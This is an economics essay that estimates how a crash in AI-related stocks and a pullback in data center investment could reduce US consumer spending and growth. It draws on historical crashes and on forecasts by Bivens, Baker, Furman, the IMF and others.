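In the same paper, from early 2026, Bivens estimated the effect of a plausible fall in share prices. The price-earnings ratio, which is the price of shares divided by the companies' yearly profits, stood at about 40. He assumed it would return to 30, slightly above its average for 1989 to 2019. If profits didn't change, share prices would fall by a quarter. He put households' shares at about $40 trillion, so they would lose $10 trillion. If they cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $200 billion a year less, or 0.65 percent of GDP.

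Bivens considered this loss about half as large, relative to the economy, as the loss of 2006–2009. He also considered it less harmful per dollar because none of it was housing wealth. He concluded that it probably wouldn't push an otherwise healthy economy into recession, even if it all happened within a year.

His own numbers give a ratio closer to two-fifths than to half. A $10 trillion loss was about 32 percent of GDP when he wrote, while the loss in the 2008 crisis was about 80 percent.

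His figure for households' shares matters much more, and it is too low. Households held $74.0 trillion of shares in June 2026, including those in funds and retirement accounts. A fall of a quarter would cost them $18.5 trillion, or 55 percent of GDP, which is more than two-thirds of the combined loss of 2006–2009. If households cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by $370 billion, or 1.1 percent of GDP. People may respond less to losses in retirement accounts, so the drop in spending could be somewhat smaller.

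A 25 percent fall is also mild for a crash, because prices tend to fall below their long-run average before they recover. If households' shares fell by 49 percent, as the S&P 500 did after 2000, the loss from their June 2026 value would be about $36 trillion. That is 108 percent of GDP, more than Americans lost on homes and shares together in the 2008 crisis. But if households cut spending by 2 cents for each dollar lost, spending would fall by 2.2 percent of GDP, less than the 3.6 percent calculated above for the 2008 losses.

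Bivens assumes that people's spending responds two or three times as strongly to a dollar of housing wealth as to a dollar of shares. The studies with the best local data support a smaller gap. Mian and colleagues found that spending fell by 5 to 7 cents for each dollar of housing wealth lost, but this includes further cuts caused by layoffs at local shops. The 3.2 cents that Chodorow-Reich and colleagues found for shares excludes such effects. If each dollar that people initially cut reduces total local spending by $1.50, removing the further cuts lowers the midpoint of the housing estimate from 6 cents to 4. But Mian and colleagues counted purchases in shops and restaurants and left out most services, so the full response to housing losses could be larger than they measured. Housing losses probably do more harm per dollar than share losses, but how much more is uncertain.

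Bivens's condition that the economy be "otherwise-healthy" is the hardest to meet, because a crash in AI shares would probably come with a fall in AI investment. He calculated that the extra consumption from share gains and the extra investment in AI had together added almost 1 percent to GDP over the previous year. He thought that losing both quickly could bring the economy close to a recession.

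## What other stock market crashes did to spending

The dot-com crash and the 2008 crisis are the best-documented cases, but hundreds of other crashes have happened since the nineteenth century. Growth usually slows after share prices collapse. Most of the deep slumps came when house prices or lenders collapsed too. American share prices also fell in 1987 and 2022, but no recession followed.

### Share busts and housing busts

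Thomas Helbling and Marco Terrones compared the two kinds of bust in *When Bubbles Burst*, an essay in the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2003). The IMF, or International Monetary Fund, monitors the world economy and lends to governments in trouble. The essay uses share prices in 19 rich countries since 1959 and house prices in 14 since 1970. It looks at every fall from a peak to a trough and counts the largest quarter of these falls as busts. Builder's *Bubble Redux*, an article in a trade magazine for home builders, gives the main results:

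| | Share busts | Housing busts |
|---|---|---|
| Price fall needed to count as a bust | more than 37% | more than 14% |
| Average price fall | 45% | 30% |
| Average length | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| Typical frequency | every 13 years | every 20 years |
| Share of booms that ended in a bust | 25% | 40% |
| Loss of output | 4% | 8% |

Housing busts did about three times as much damage as stock market crashes for the same percentage fall in prices. The loss of output was 2.7 percent for each 10 percent fall in house prices and 0.9 percent for each 10 percent fall in share prices. The IMF, quoted in the Sun Journal, said this was because housing busts reduce consumption more and banks usually have a lot of money at risk in real estate.

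A 4 percent loss of output doesn't necessarily mean a recession. Helbling and Terrones compared output three years after the peak in prices with where it would have been if the growth of the previous three years had continued. An economy that had been growing by 3 percent a year and ended up 4 percent below that path would still have grown by about 1.6 percent a year. Growth is often unusually fast during a boom, so some of the measured loss is only a return to normal growth.

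*Bubble Redux* calls the study controversial and reports the objection that it ignored local conditions, such as immigration and low interest rates in the United States. American house prices then fell by about 30 percent after 2006, the same as the average fall in the study's housing busts.

### Booms paid for with debt

Òscar Jordà, Moritz Schularick and Alan Taylor went further back in *Leveraged Bubbles* (2015), which covers 17 countries since 1870. They defined a bubble as a rise in inflation-adjusted prices to more than one standard deviation above their long-run trend, followed by a fall of at least 15 percent within three years. They separated bubbles that came with unusually fast growth in bank lending from those that did not, and followed GDP per person for five years after the start of each recession.

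Equitable Growth's *Debt, equity, and differences among financial bubbles* summarizes three economists' findings on recessions after asset price bubbles. Recessions after share bubbles were no worse than other recessions when there had been no credit boom, but were deeper and had slower recoveries when there had been one. Housing bubbles did considerable harm even without a credit boom, and after a housing bubble with one, economies took five years on average to recover fully. The economists also tested which recessions came with a financial crisis. They report in the World Economic Forum's *What are the economic costs of asset price bubbles?* (2015) that a credit boom is more dangerous together with an asset price boom than alone, and that housing bubbles are more dangerous than share bubbles.

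This study only compares recessions with other recessions, so it does not show that a share bubble without debt is harmless, though people often cite it as evidence of that. If a share crash caused an ordinary recession that would not otherwise have happened, the study would record a recession of normal depth and find no extra harm. It shows how bad a recession is likely to be once it starts, but gives little evidence about whether a crash will start one.

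It is also unclear whether the AI boom would count as a credit boom. The study measures debt by bank lending, but much of the borrowing for data centers comes from bond investors and private credit funds. An AI bust could therefore be classified as a share bubble without a credit boom, even if the owners of data centers had borrowed heavily.

### How often a depression follows

*Stock-market crashes and depressions* (Barro and Ursúa, 2017) measures how often crashes coincided with the most severe downturns. It defines a crash as a loss of at least 25 percent on shares after inflation, over one or more years, and a depression as a fall of at least 10 percent in GDP or consumption. In data for 30 countries up to 2006, there were 232 crashes and 100 depressions. Seventy-one of the crashes, or 31 percent, coincided with a depression, and 10 percent of crashes coincided with a fall in GDP or consumption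 of at least 25 percent.

War was involved in 41 percent of the matched cases. An invasion destroys both a country's stock market and its output, so the crash doesn't cause the fall in output. Leaving out major wars, Barro counted 41 depressions linked to 209 crashes, or about one in five, in a slightly larger set of countries, according to The New Republic's *Sizing Up The Odds Of A Depression*. In early 2009, Barro's *What Are the Odds of a Depression?* gave the United States roughly the same odds. American GDP fell by about 4 percent in the recession then under way, far short of the threshold for a depression.

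The New Republic objected that Barro was pooling rich countries after the Second World War with everyone else. Most of the depressions linked to crashes since the war struck poorer countries, for example in Latin America in the 1980s and Asia in the late 1990s. The United States has had only two depressions by Barro's definition since 1870, from 1917 to 1921 and from 1929 to 1933.

The 31 percent figure is of limited use for judging an AI crash. It counts only slumps in which output fell by 10 percent or more, and it is too high an estimate of that risk for a rich country at peace. It is also too low an estimate of the chance of any recession, because it leaves out smaller slumps, including those of 2001 and 2008.

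### Crashes with and without trouble in the bond market

Mishkin and White (2002), in *U.S. Stock Market Crashes and Their Aftermath*, examined fifteen US crashes over a hundred years. They judged how much each one strained the financial system by the gap between the interest rates on risky and safe bonds. The gap widens when lenders fear defaults, because they demand much higher rates from risky borrowers.

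Mishkin and White's groups can be combined with the NBER's recession dates. The last column counts crashes with a recession in the same year or the next:

| What happened to the gap | Crashes | With a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Little change | 1903, 1940, 1946, 1962, 2000 | 2 of 5 |
| Little lasting change, after the Federal Reserve stepped in | 1929, 1987 | 1 of 2 |
| Clear widening | 1907, 1917, 1920, 1930–33, 1937, 1969–70, 1973–74, 1990 | 8 of 8 |

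All eight crashes in which the gap widened clearly came with recessions, as did three of the other seven. If the gap were unrelated to recessions, a split this lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 40 times. Mishkin and White conclude that central banks should worry about financial instability rather than crashes themselves, even when a bubble has burst.

This pattern is weaker evidence than it looks, because lenders also charge risky borrowers more when they expect a recession. Some of the eight gaps may have widened for that reason rather than because the crash had damaged the financial system. The crashes of 1929 and 1930–33 were also part of the same depression. In 1929, New York banks, with help from the Federal Reserve, took over loans to stockbrokers that other lenders were calling in. This kept the bond market calm for a while, but spending fell anyway, which does not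 fit the pattern well.

### The railway mania of the 1840s

A crash can also take years to reduce investment. British railway shares roughly doubled between 1843 and the summer of 1845, then lost about two-thirds of their value by 1850. But spending on railway construction kept growing for two years after share prices peaked. It reached almost 7 percent of British GDP in 1847, according to estimates by the mathematician and historian Andrew Odlyzko. By comparison, American spending on data centers and their equipment is about 2.5 percent of GDP.

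Construction continued because shareholders had already promised to pay for it. A buyer usually put down a deposit of about 10 percent, and the company demanded the rest in installments, known as calls, as the work went on. A shopkeeper who had bought ten £20 shares might have paid £20 and still owe £180. He owed that money even if the share price collapsed, unless he could find someone to take over both the shares and the debt.

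The calls funded work for builders and ironworks, but to meet them the shopkeeper had to cut back at home or take money out of his business. Britain also had to pay for large imports of grain after bad harvests, and the Bank of England raised interest rates as its gold reserves ran down. A banking panic broke out in October 1847, and a slump in trade followed. Railway building then shrank too, and the number of people working on new lines fell from about 250,000 in 1847 to about 60,000 in 1850. Companies never built roughly a third of the miles that Parliament had approved.

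AI companies have made similar commitments, including more than $1 trillion of leases that have not yet started. If AI shares crashed, these contracts would probably keep construction going for a year or more, which would give lower interest rates time to take effect. Thousands of middle-class families had to cut their own spending to pay the calls on their railway shares, but most AI commitments fall on a few very large companies, which could pay for a long time without any household having to cut back. These companies could also renegotiate, or pay a fee to cancel, more easily than the families could.

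### Uncertainty after the crash of 1929

American share prices fell by almost half between early September and mid-November 1929. The economy had been in recession since August, so the crash did not start the downturn, but spending fell much faster afterwards.

Christina Romer, in *The Great Crash and the Onset of the Great Depression* (1990), argued that spending fell after the 1929 crash mainly because of uncertainty rather than lost wealth. In the last months of 1929, purchases of durable goods such as cars and furniture dropped sharply, while spending on perishable goods such as food rose slightly. People who feel poorer should cut back on both, but people who are unsure what they will earn next year have a reason to cut back only on durables. A clerk who may lose his job in the spring gains nothing by putting off buying groceries, but he can easily drive his old car for another six months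 and avoid buying a new one that he could resell only at a loss.

Romer supported this with two other kinds of evidence. Economic forecasters became much less sure of their predictions after the crash. In the decades before the Second World War, American factories made fewer consumer durables in years when share prices swung widely.

But purchases of durables drop in every recession, and a recession was already under way. Shareholders were also richer than most people and more likely to be buying a car, so a wealth effect could have produced some of the same pattern. Martha Olney offered another explanation in 1999. Many families had bought cars on installment plans, and a family that fell behind could lose both the car and everything it had already paid. To avoid this, families cut their other spending in 1930 as soon as their incomes seemed at risk.

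Romer's argument covers only the first year or so. Output fell by about a quarter between 1929 and 1933, and most economists blame the later, larger part of the fall on bank failures and a shrinking money supply.

If she is right, estimates based on the wealth effect alone understate the danger. Few American households owned shares in 1929, but anyone with a job could worry about losing it. In late 2026, the bottom 90 percent of households hold little stock and would lose little in a crash, but they could still put off buying cars.

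### Why there was no recession after 1987

On October 19, 1987, the Dow Jones index of large American companies fell by 22.6 percent, still its largest one-day percentage fall. The market lost about 30 percent, or roughly $1 trillion, in four trading days, according to *Stock market crashes*. Financial Advisor's *The lessons of Black Monday* notes that the Federal Reserve had been tightening monetary policy that year, and many economists expected a recession in 1988. Instead, GDP grew by about 4 percent.

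The loss in the 1987 crash was small compared with the roughly $3.1 trillion Americans spent each year. If people cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar of wealth they lost, a $1 trillion loss would reduce consumption by $30 billion, or 1 percent of a year's total, spread over two years. Much of the lost wealth was also new. Share prices had soared earlier in 1987, and the Dow ended the year slightly above where it had started. People who had not yet begun to spend their gains had little to cut back.

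The morning after the 1987 crash, the Federal Reserve announced that it stood ready to supply cash to the financial system. It pressed banks to keep lending to brokers, who needed money to settle their customers' trades, and let its policy rate fall from about 7.5 percent to below 7. Neely (2003), in *The Federal Reserve Responds to Crises*, treats 1987 as one of several cases in which the central bank supplied cash to protect the economy from a crisis in financial markets.

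The economist Scott Sumner draws a stronger conclusion in The Money Illusion's *The 1987 stock market crash; myths and reality* (2013). He calls it a myth that the crash reduced demand by reducing wealth. He thinks the Federal Reserve determines demand, and that its policy remained expansionary. This resembles Caballero and Simsek's argument about interest rates. The recession of 2001 is a problem for both arguments, because it came despite much larger rate cuts.

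Besides policy, two other things helped the economy in 1988. The dollar had fallen a long way since 1985, and American exports grew by about 16 percent after inflation. Companies also had no excess equipment to work off, because the 1987 crash, unlike an AI crash, did not follow an investment boom.

### Why there was no recession after 2022

The 2022 stock market decline is a harder test because the Federal Reserve was also making credit more expensive, raising its policy rate from almost zero in March to more than 4.25 percent in December. The Nasdaq lost 33 percent that year, Nvidia lost half its value and Meta lost almost two-thirds. Households lost roughly $10 trillion on shares.

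If households cut yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar of stock wealth they lost, the 2022 losses should eventually have reduced it by $300 billion, or 1.7 percent. At 1 cent per dollar, the reduction should have been 0.6 percent. Household consumption still grew by about 3 percent after inflation in 2022 and 2.5 percent in 2023. Early figures showed GDP falling slightly in the first two quarters of 2022, but the NBER never declared a recession, and employers added more than 4 million jobs during the year.

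Demand was already too high. Inflation reached 9 percent in June 2022, and there were almost two vacancies for every unemployed worker. If share losses reduced spending by 1 or 2 percent, they mostly reduced the number of orders and vacancies that companies could not fill. American households also had around $2 trillion more in savings than usual, left over from the pandemic. Most homeowners had mortgages at low fixed rates, so higher interest rates did not raise their payments.

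The cause of the fall also mattered. Share prices dropped mainly because interest rates rose, and higher rates make future profits worth less today. Technology companies laid off more than 100,000 people, but the big cloud companies kept building data centers. Prices then recovered quickly, and the S&P 500 was back at its old record by January 2024. Household spending responds slowly to share prices, so the full effect did not have time to build up.

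Few of these conditions held in late 2026. Inflation was high again, but the extra savings from the pandemic were gone, payrolls were shrinking slightly, and investors had doubts about AI profits.

### China's AI crash of 2026

AI shares have already crashed in China. The STAR 50, an index of leading technology companies listed in Shanghai, fell 40 percent in less than four months, erasing about $480 billion of market value (The Straits Times, *In China, the AI bubble has already burst*, 2026). Its companies had been worth nearly 250 times their yearly profits and were still worth about 100 times after the fall. *The AI bust is a growing threat to China's economy* (Ma, 2026) reports that the index was down 44 percent by November 21. Traders blamed high prices, tax bills and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese equipment.

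The losses extended beyond AI shares. Mainland Chinese shares as a whole lost an estimated $2.4 trillion in value between May and late October, according to EconoTimes' *Bloomberg Estimates $2.4 Trillion Loss in China’s Mainland Share-Market Value* (2026).

Official statistics show weak demand both early in the stock market's fall and after months of losses. The table takes GDP from Li's *Global Times* report (2026), July figures from China Economic Review's *STOCK MARKET REVIEW* (2026), unemployment up to September from Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026), and October figures from 彭 (2026), in *中国发布丨10月国民经济运行总体平稳、向新向优*. All figures except unemployment are changes from a year earlier.

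| | Before or early in the fall | Later |
|---|---|---|
| GDP | +5.0% (January–March), +4.3% (April–June) | +4.5% (July–September) |
| Retail sales | +0.6% (July) | +1.1% (September), +0.4% (October) |
| Investment in buildings and equipment | −6.7% (January–July) | −8.1% (January–October) |
| Urban unemployment rate | 5.3% (August) | 5.1% (October) |

Yu (2026), in *China's Retail Sales Growth Slows to 0.4%, Missing Forecasts*, attributes October's slowdown to a slump in car sales and to purchases that shoppers had made earlier. Any effect of the share losses on spending would be hard to see so soon. Chinese households spend roughly $8.5 trillion a year. If they owned half of the shares that lost $2.4 trillion, and cut spending by 3 cents for each dollar they lost, their spending would fall by $36 billion, or 0.4 percent, and much of that would come only in 2027. The long decline in property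 values is a much better explanation for shoppers' caution, since property makes up about 70 percent of household wealth.

The fall in investment also comes largely from property, where spending fell 21.6 percent in the first ten months of the year. Investment in high-technology industries still grew by 4.0 percent, and investment in information services grew by 20.5 percent. That suggests the crash had not yet stopped Chinese companies from building for AI, though listings and share sales may become harder. Hong Hao of Lotus Asset Management told reporters that many companies hoping to list would now have to stop their plans.

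Two things limited the harm. Before the crash, regulators had cracked down on borrowing to buy shares, so fewer investors had to sell. Exports also rose 28.7 percent in October from a year earlier. AsiaOne's *China's economy falters as factory output, retail sales undershoot expectations* (2026) describes AI as the main driver of the export boom, which has offset weak demand at home.

This makes China a poor guide to an American crash. Chinese AI shares collapsed while the rest of the world was still spending heavily on AI equipment. If the American boom ended, no larger boom elsewhere would make up for it, and Chinese factories would lose orders as well.

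China's cabinet also intervened on November 27, calling for more share buybacks and for state funds to steady the market, and the STAR Composite, a broader index than the STAR 50, rose 14.2 percent that day, according to Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026).

### Problems with the evidence

There have been very few technology busts. The railway mania and the dot-com boom ended in recessions, while the fall in American technology shares in 2022 did not, and China's has not so far. With only four cases, the chance of a recession after such a bust could be anywhere from about 7 to 93 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Including other crashes, such as a wartime sell-off or a property collapse in a poor country, would narrow the range, but those cases are less like AI.

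Researchers also identify bubbles in hindsight. Jordà and colleagues count a boom as a bubble only if prices later fall by at least 15 percent, so they leave out shares that rose just as far and stayed there. In the IMF data, three-quarters of share booms did not end in a bust. Studies of past bubbles therefore can't settle whether the AI boom is one. The number of crashes also depends on the threshold used. American shares lost about 23 percent in 2022, including dividends and after inflation. A slightly larger fall would have met Barro and Ursúa's 25 percent threshold and counted as another crash without a depression.

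The hardest problem is the leading indicator effect, in which investors sell stocks because they expect a recession. Every study described here would therefore find that slumps tend to follow crashes even if crashes had no effect on spending. Investors are also often wrong about recessions. The economist Paul Samuelson joked in 1966 that Wall Street had "predicted nine out of the last five recessions".

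Crashes with no obvious bad news behind them give the best evidence of what falling share prices do by themselves. October 1987 comes closest, since economists still disagree about what caused it. Spending held up well, which suggests that a sudden fall in share prices need not do much harm. But that is a single case, and the loss was about a third of a year's consumption, whereas a 30 percent fall in late 2026 would cost Americans almost a full year's.

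## How large a fall in demand an AI bust would cause

In November 2026, forecasts of what an AI bust would do to the American economy ranged from a modest slowdown to an almost certain recession. Forecasters mostly used the same arithmetic but disagreed about how far share prices would fall, how much each dollar of stock losses would reduce spending, and how the Federal Reserve would respond.

### Baker's calculation

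Baker supposes that the American stock market, worth about $80 trillion, loses 30 percent of its value, or $24 trillion. If shareholders cut their yearly spending by 3 cents for each dollar they lose, consumption falls by $720 billion, or 2.1 percent of GDP. He thinks a cut of this size, together with the end of the AI investment boom, would almost certainly cause a recession. If shareholders cut spending by only 1 cent per dollar lost, consumption falls by $240 billion, or 0.7 percent of GDP.

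Baker counts every share in the market, including those that foreigners own. American households held $74.0 trillion of shares in June 2026, so a 30 percent fall would cost them $22.2 trillion, slightly less than his figure. But that total, which comes from the Federal Reserve, includes shares in foreign and unlisted companies, which might fall less. Subtracting the roughly $18 trillion that foreigners own from Baker's $80 trillion leaves $62 trillion, and a 30 percent fall would reduce that by $18.6 trillion. If households spent 3 cents less for each dollar they lost, they would cut spending by about $560 billion, or 1.7 percent of GDP.

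Lower investment would reduce demand further. A fall in data center spending to its earlier trend would directly cost American producers about $110 billion a year if imports make up 75 percent of that spending, or $220 billion if they make up 50 percent.

| 30 percent fall in share prices | Loss on shares | Cut in consumption | Lost AI investment, net of imports | Total, share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
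| Whole market, 3 cents (Baker) | $24 trillion | $720 billion | not counted | 2.1% |
| Whole market, 1 cent | $24 trillion | $240 billion | not counted | 0.7% |
| US households' shares, 3 cents | $22.2 trillion | $666 billion | not counted | 2.0% |
| US households' shares, 1 cent | $22.2 trillion | $222 billion | not counted | 0.7% |
| Households' shares and investment, 3 cents, 75% imported | $22.2 trillion | $666 billion | $110 billion | 2.3% |
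| Households' shares and investment, 1 cent, 75% imported | $22.2 trillion | $222 billion | $110 billion | 1.0% |
| Households' shares and investment, 3 cents, 50% imported | $22.2 trillion | $666 billion | $220 billion | 2.6% |
| Households' shares and investment, 1 cent, 50% imported | $22.2 trillion | $222 billion | $220 billion | 1.3% |

Households buy imports too. If imports make up a tenth of the spending they cut, the 2.3 percent becomes 2.1 percent and the 1.0 percent becomes 0.9 percent.

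A fall in AI shares alone is unlikely to bring the whole market down by 30 percent. Furman reports that seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of American public companies since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Their value more than tripled, while the rest of the market rose by about half. On those figures, the seven make up roughly a quarter of the market today. If they lost all their gains since 2022 and other shares held steady, the market would fall by about 17 percent. For the market to fall by 30 percent, the other shares would also have to lose about 18 percent.

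A wider definition of AI shares gives a larger estimate. Bivens, in *Too many thoughts on AI driven spending*, attributes 50 to 60 percent of the market's growth since 2022 to AI-related stocks. Losing all of that growth would lower the market by 21 to 25 percent. For the market to fall by Baker's 30 percent, either AI shares would have to drop below their 2022 values or the panic would have to spread to companies with little connection to AI. Either is plausible, given that the S&P 500 lost 49 percent in the dot-com crash.

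### When slower growth becomes falling output

A first loss of 2 percent of GDP doesn't mean that GDP will be 2 percent lower a year later than it is now. The economy would otherwise have grown, and the loss arrives gradually. Growth in the first year after a crash is roughly:

g = g₀ − s × k × L

Output falls over the year if s × k × L is larger than g₀, the growth expected without a crash. Here L is the initial loss of spending on American output, as a percentage of GDP. The multiplier and any policy response determine k, the total loss per dollar of initial loss, and s is the share of that total that arrives in the first year.

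The forecasts for g₀ come from large banks, which expect growth of 1.9 to 2.5 percent in 2027, down from 2.6 percent in 2026, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街大行预测2027年美国GDP增速降至1.9%至2.5%，AI投资越过峰值* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Bloomberg. The table uses 2.2 percent for g₀ and a multiplier of 1.55, assuming no interest rate cuts. Shareholders take up to two years to adjust their spending, so perhaps half of the fall in demand would come in the first year. More would come that year if companies canceled data centers quickly.

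| First loss (L) | Example | Growth if half arrives in a year | Growth if three-quarters arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9% | 30% fall, 1 cent, AI investment back to trend | 1.5% | 1.2% |
| 2.1% | 30% fall, 3 cents, AI investment back to trend | 0.6% | −0.2% |
| 3.3% | 50% fall, 3 cents, AI investment back to trend | −0.4% | −1.6% |

If each dollar of stock losses cuts demand by 1 cent, a 30 percent crash slows the economy but leaves it growing. At 3 cents, the result depends on how quickly people and companies react and on what the Federal Reserve does. If rate cuts offset a third of the lost demand within the year, growth in the middle row rises from −0.2 percent to 0.6 percent.

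Growth of 0.6 percent could still feel like a recession, and the NBER might call it one. If an hour of work produces 2 percent more than a year earlier, companies can produce 0.6 percent more with 1.4 percent fewer hours, a reduction equivalent to about two million jobs. The NBER identified a recession in 2001 even though GDP grew over the year as a whole.

The banks' forecasts also assume that AI investment keeps growing, so a bust would remove that growth too. If data center spending was going to rise by another half a percent of GDP, with three-quarters of the increase imported, g₀ falls by only about 0.1 points.

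### Furman's simulation

A calculation like Baker's leaves out how interest rates, incomes and trade respond to each other. Furman tried to include these responses by using FRB/US, a Federal Reserve statistical model with 284 equations, about 60 of them estimated from decades of data.

He first added the boom in data center spending since mid-2024 to the model, with 75 percent of it imported, and then the rise in share prices. He left out any productivity gains. People in the model form expectations from past patterns in the data, so they don't plan for a richer future based on what AI can do.

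| What Furman simulated | Effect on GDP | Effect on the unemployment rate |
|---|---|---|
| Data center boom alone, by the third quarter of 2026 | +0.3% | −0.1 points |
| Data center boom and share gains, by the third quarter of 2026 | +0.6% | −0.3 points |
| Data center spending levels off at 1.6% of GDP, by the end of 2028 | +0.45% | −0.25 points |
| Data center spending grows by a further 0.5% of GDP a year, by the end of 2028 | +0.7% | −0.35 points |

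The last two rows leave out the stock market. The effects are small mainly because of imports, and partly because of interest rates. The boom began when the economy was already at what the Federal Reserve considers full employment, with inflation above its target. In the simulation, the Fed responds by raising interest rates, which holds back home building and other investment that depends on borrowing.

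In the FRB/US model, rises and falls have effects of almost the same size. If the data center boom ended and the AI share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a percentage point lower in the first year and a quarter point lower in the second, which Furman describes as "nothing resembling a recession". Chinn (2026), in *Furman and FRB/US on the AI Boom’s Impact*, recommends the analysis for seeing how the parts of the economy interact.

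With a 75 percent import share, American output would directly lose about 0.6 percent of GDP even if companies stopped buying all data centers, computers and communications equipment, including the amount they were already buying before the boom. It is therefore hard to see how a large cut in AI investment could by itself "cripple economic growth." The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Political Wire's *What an AI Bust Could Mean for the Economy* (2026), reported that many people think such a cut could do so even if share prices only deflate.

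The simulated event is milder than Baker's crash. In the simulation, share gains account for about 0.3 percent of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Without any policy response, spending would fall by that much after a loss of $10 trillion if households cut spending by 1 cent for each dollar lost, or after a loss of $3.3 trillion if they cut it by 3 cents. The central bank's response offsets some of the effect, so the loss in the simulation may be larger than these figures, but Baker considers a loss of $24 trillion.

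A bust would probably also hurt demand more than the boom helped it. The boom took more than two years to build up, whereas companies could cancel orders within months. They might also cut spending below its pre-boom trend if they found that they owned too many data centers. Lenders may refuse credit to a borrower whose assets have lost value, but a rise in value makes credit only slightly cheaper. FRB/US represents such a breakdown in lending poorly, which helps explain why Federal Reserve staff underestimated unemployment in 2008.

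One feature of the simulation works in the opposite direction. The central bank follows an "inertial" rule, which in the model's standard version is:

i = 0.85 × i₋₁ + 0.15 × i*

In the simulation, the central bank moves its policy rate each quarter only 15 percent of the way towards the rate implied by inflation and output. If that rate is two percentage points below the current one, the bank cuts by 0.3 points in the first quarter and by about one point in a year. The Federal Reserve cut by 4.75 points during 2001. If it moved that fast again, it could offset more of the loss than the central bank does in the simulation.

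Furman presents the exercise as one model's result and leaves open whether a bust would mirror the boom. He has also concluded that the stock market is a bigger danger to the economy than the data centers.

### Estimates based on shareholders' spending

Mitra and Rapach consider falls of 25, 35 and 50 percent in the S&P 500. They count a fall of 25 percent or more as large and find five since the mid-twentieth century, about one every fifteen years. They estimate only the effect on household spending, using data on what households own and how much of a change in stock wealth they spend. They describe the resulting drops in consumption as sizable by historical standards and important for the business cycle.

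Whether that description holds depends a great deal on the MPC. Applying 1 cent and 3 cents to the $74.0 trillion that households own gives the following results for the same three falls:

| Fall in share prices | Households' loss | Cut in yearly consumption at 1 cent | Cut at 3 cents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $18.5 trillion | $185 billion (0.8%) | $555 billion (2.5%) |
| 35% | $25.9 trillion | $259 billion (1.2%) | $777 billion (3.5%) |
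| 50% | $37.0 trillion | $370 billion (1.6%) | $1,110 billion (4.9%) |

American consumption fell by about 3 percent in the 2007–2009 recession, the worst since the 1930s, and did not fall in 2001. If households spend 3 cents less for each dollar of stock wealth they lose, a 35 percent crash would reduce consumption by more than it fell in 2007–2009, although the reduction is relative to consumption that would otherwise have grown. If they spend 1 cent less, even a 50 percent crash would reduce consumption by less than it grows in a normal year.

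The Economist's *How AI setback, high valuations, falling stocks, weak consumer demand could spark*, from late 2025, estimates that a fall in share prices like the dot-com bust would reduce households' net worth by 8 percent and their spending by 1.6 percent of GDP, enough for a recession, though not necessarily a deep one. Household net worth was about $180 trillion at the time, which implies that households would cut spending by roughly 3.4 cents for each dollar of wealth they lost.

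The Economist's figure of an 8 percent loss of net worth assumes that stocks make up 21 percent of Americans' wealth, which is a low estimate. Share prices would have to fall by about 38 percent to cause that loss. On the Federal Reserve's broadest measure, shares made up 37.8 percent of net worth in June 2026. By that measure, the same fall in share prices would cost households $28 trillion, and if they spent 3.4 cents less for each dollar lost, spending would fall by 2.9 percent of GDP. Although The Economist's estimate of stock ownership is low, it assumes that people cut spending by a fairly large amount for each dollar they lose.

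Goldman Sachs's estimates are smaller. Its chief economist, Jan Hatzius, estimates that the wealth effect of AI added 0.4 percentage points to the growth of American consumer spending over the past year, or 0.25 percent of GDP (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). He expects this boost to fade, gradually if share prices do reasonably well and more sharply if AI shares keep falling.

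The 0.4-point boost to consumption growth would end once share prices stopped rising and people had adjusted to their past gains, even if prices didn't fall. If households then lost a year's gains as quickly as they had made them, consumption growth would be about 0.8 points lower than in the past year. That would be noticeable but would not cause a recession by itself. Hatzius still expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits.

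Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, expects share prices to fall gradually, leaving the S&P 500 17 percent below its October peak at the end of 2027 (Ma 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*). It expects AI investment to slow in 2027 and shrink in 2028, when it would drag down GDP. A 17 percent fall in share prices would cost households about $12.6 trillion. If they spent 3 cents less for each dollar lost, their spending would fall by 1.1 percent of GDP, but over two or three years, which leaves time for other spending to grow. Investment would fall well after share prices did, as in the railway mania.

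The other large banks do not expect a bust in 2027 either. JPMorgan's economists, under Michael Feroli, predict a benign slowdown in AI spending, though they compare the economy to a single-engine plane, where any worry about the engine matters more. Bank of America's team, under Aditya Bhave, says that a collapse in AI investment would pull down share prices, consumption and jobs, and that the Federal Reserve would have to cut rates, according to 凤凰网.

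### The IMF's scenario

In an IMF scenario published in October 2025, a moderate correction in AI shares and generally more expensive credit lower world growth by 0.4 percentage points in the first year, according to the IMF's *World Economic Outlook Update* (2026). The fund was still using this scenario as a reference in 2026. It calls the effect highly uncertain and says it depends on how financial conditions react.

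This estimate is for the whole world, and tech-heavy regions would lose more. Even if the United States were hit twice as hard as the average, it would lose only 0.8 points of growth. But the scenario assumes a moderate correction. The IMF's *Global economy shakes off tariff shock amid tech driven boom* (2026) warns that losses could be larger if investment in technology also fell sharply, share prices dropped further and productivity fell short of expectations. It estimates a possible gain of 0.3 points if AI does better than expected.

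In its main forecast, from October 2026, the IMF expects the American economy to grow by 2.3 percent in both 2026 and 2027. It assumes that AI demand will moderate and that oil and gas shipments through the Strait of Hormuz will resume by March 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*).

### Why Krugman expects a recession and Chinn a slowdown

Paul Krugman (2026) gives the gloomiest forecast, writing in *After the Bubble Bursts* that a burst AI bubble "will almost surely cause a recession". He considers the depth of that recession highly uncertain but expects it to be worse than the slump after the dot-com boom. He thinks recovery would be painfully slow, with high unemployment for several years, and that the policy response would probably be inadequate. He leaves open whether AI is a bubble.

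Menzie Chinn reaches a much milder conclusion. On Econbrowser, he assumes that shareholders don't recover the roughly $3 trillion they had lost by early November. If consumption falls by 2.7 cents for each dollar of lost wealth, it would be about $80 billion, or 0.4 percent, lower. Consumption had grown by 2.5 percent in the previous year, so it would keep growing, and a fall in imports would offset much of the lost AI investment. Chinn describes this as a sort of consensus. He adds that a disorderly fall in the markets would create uncertainty, which itself reduces demand, and ends with "So who knows."

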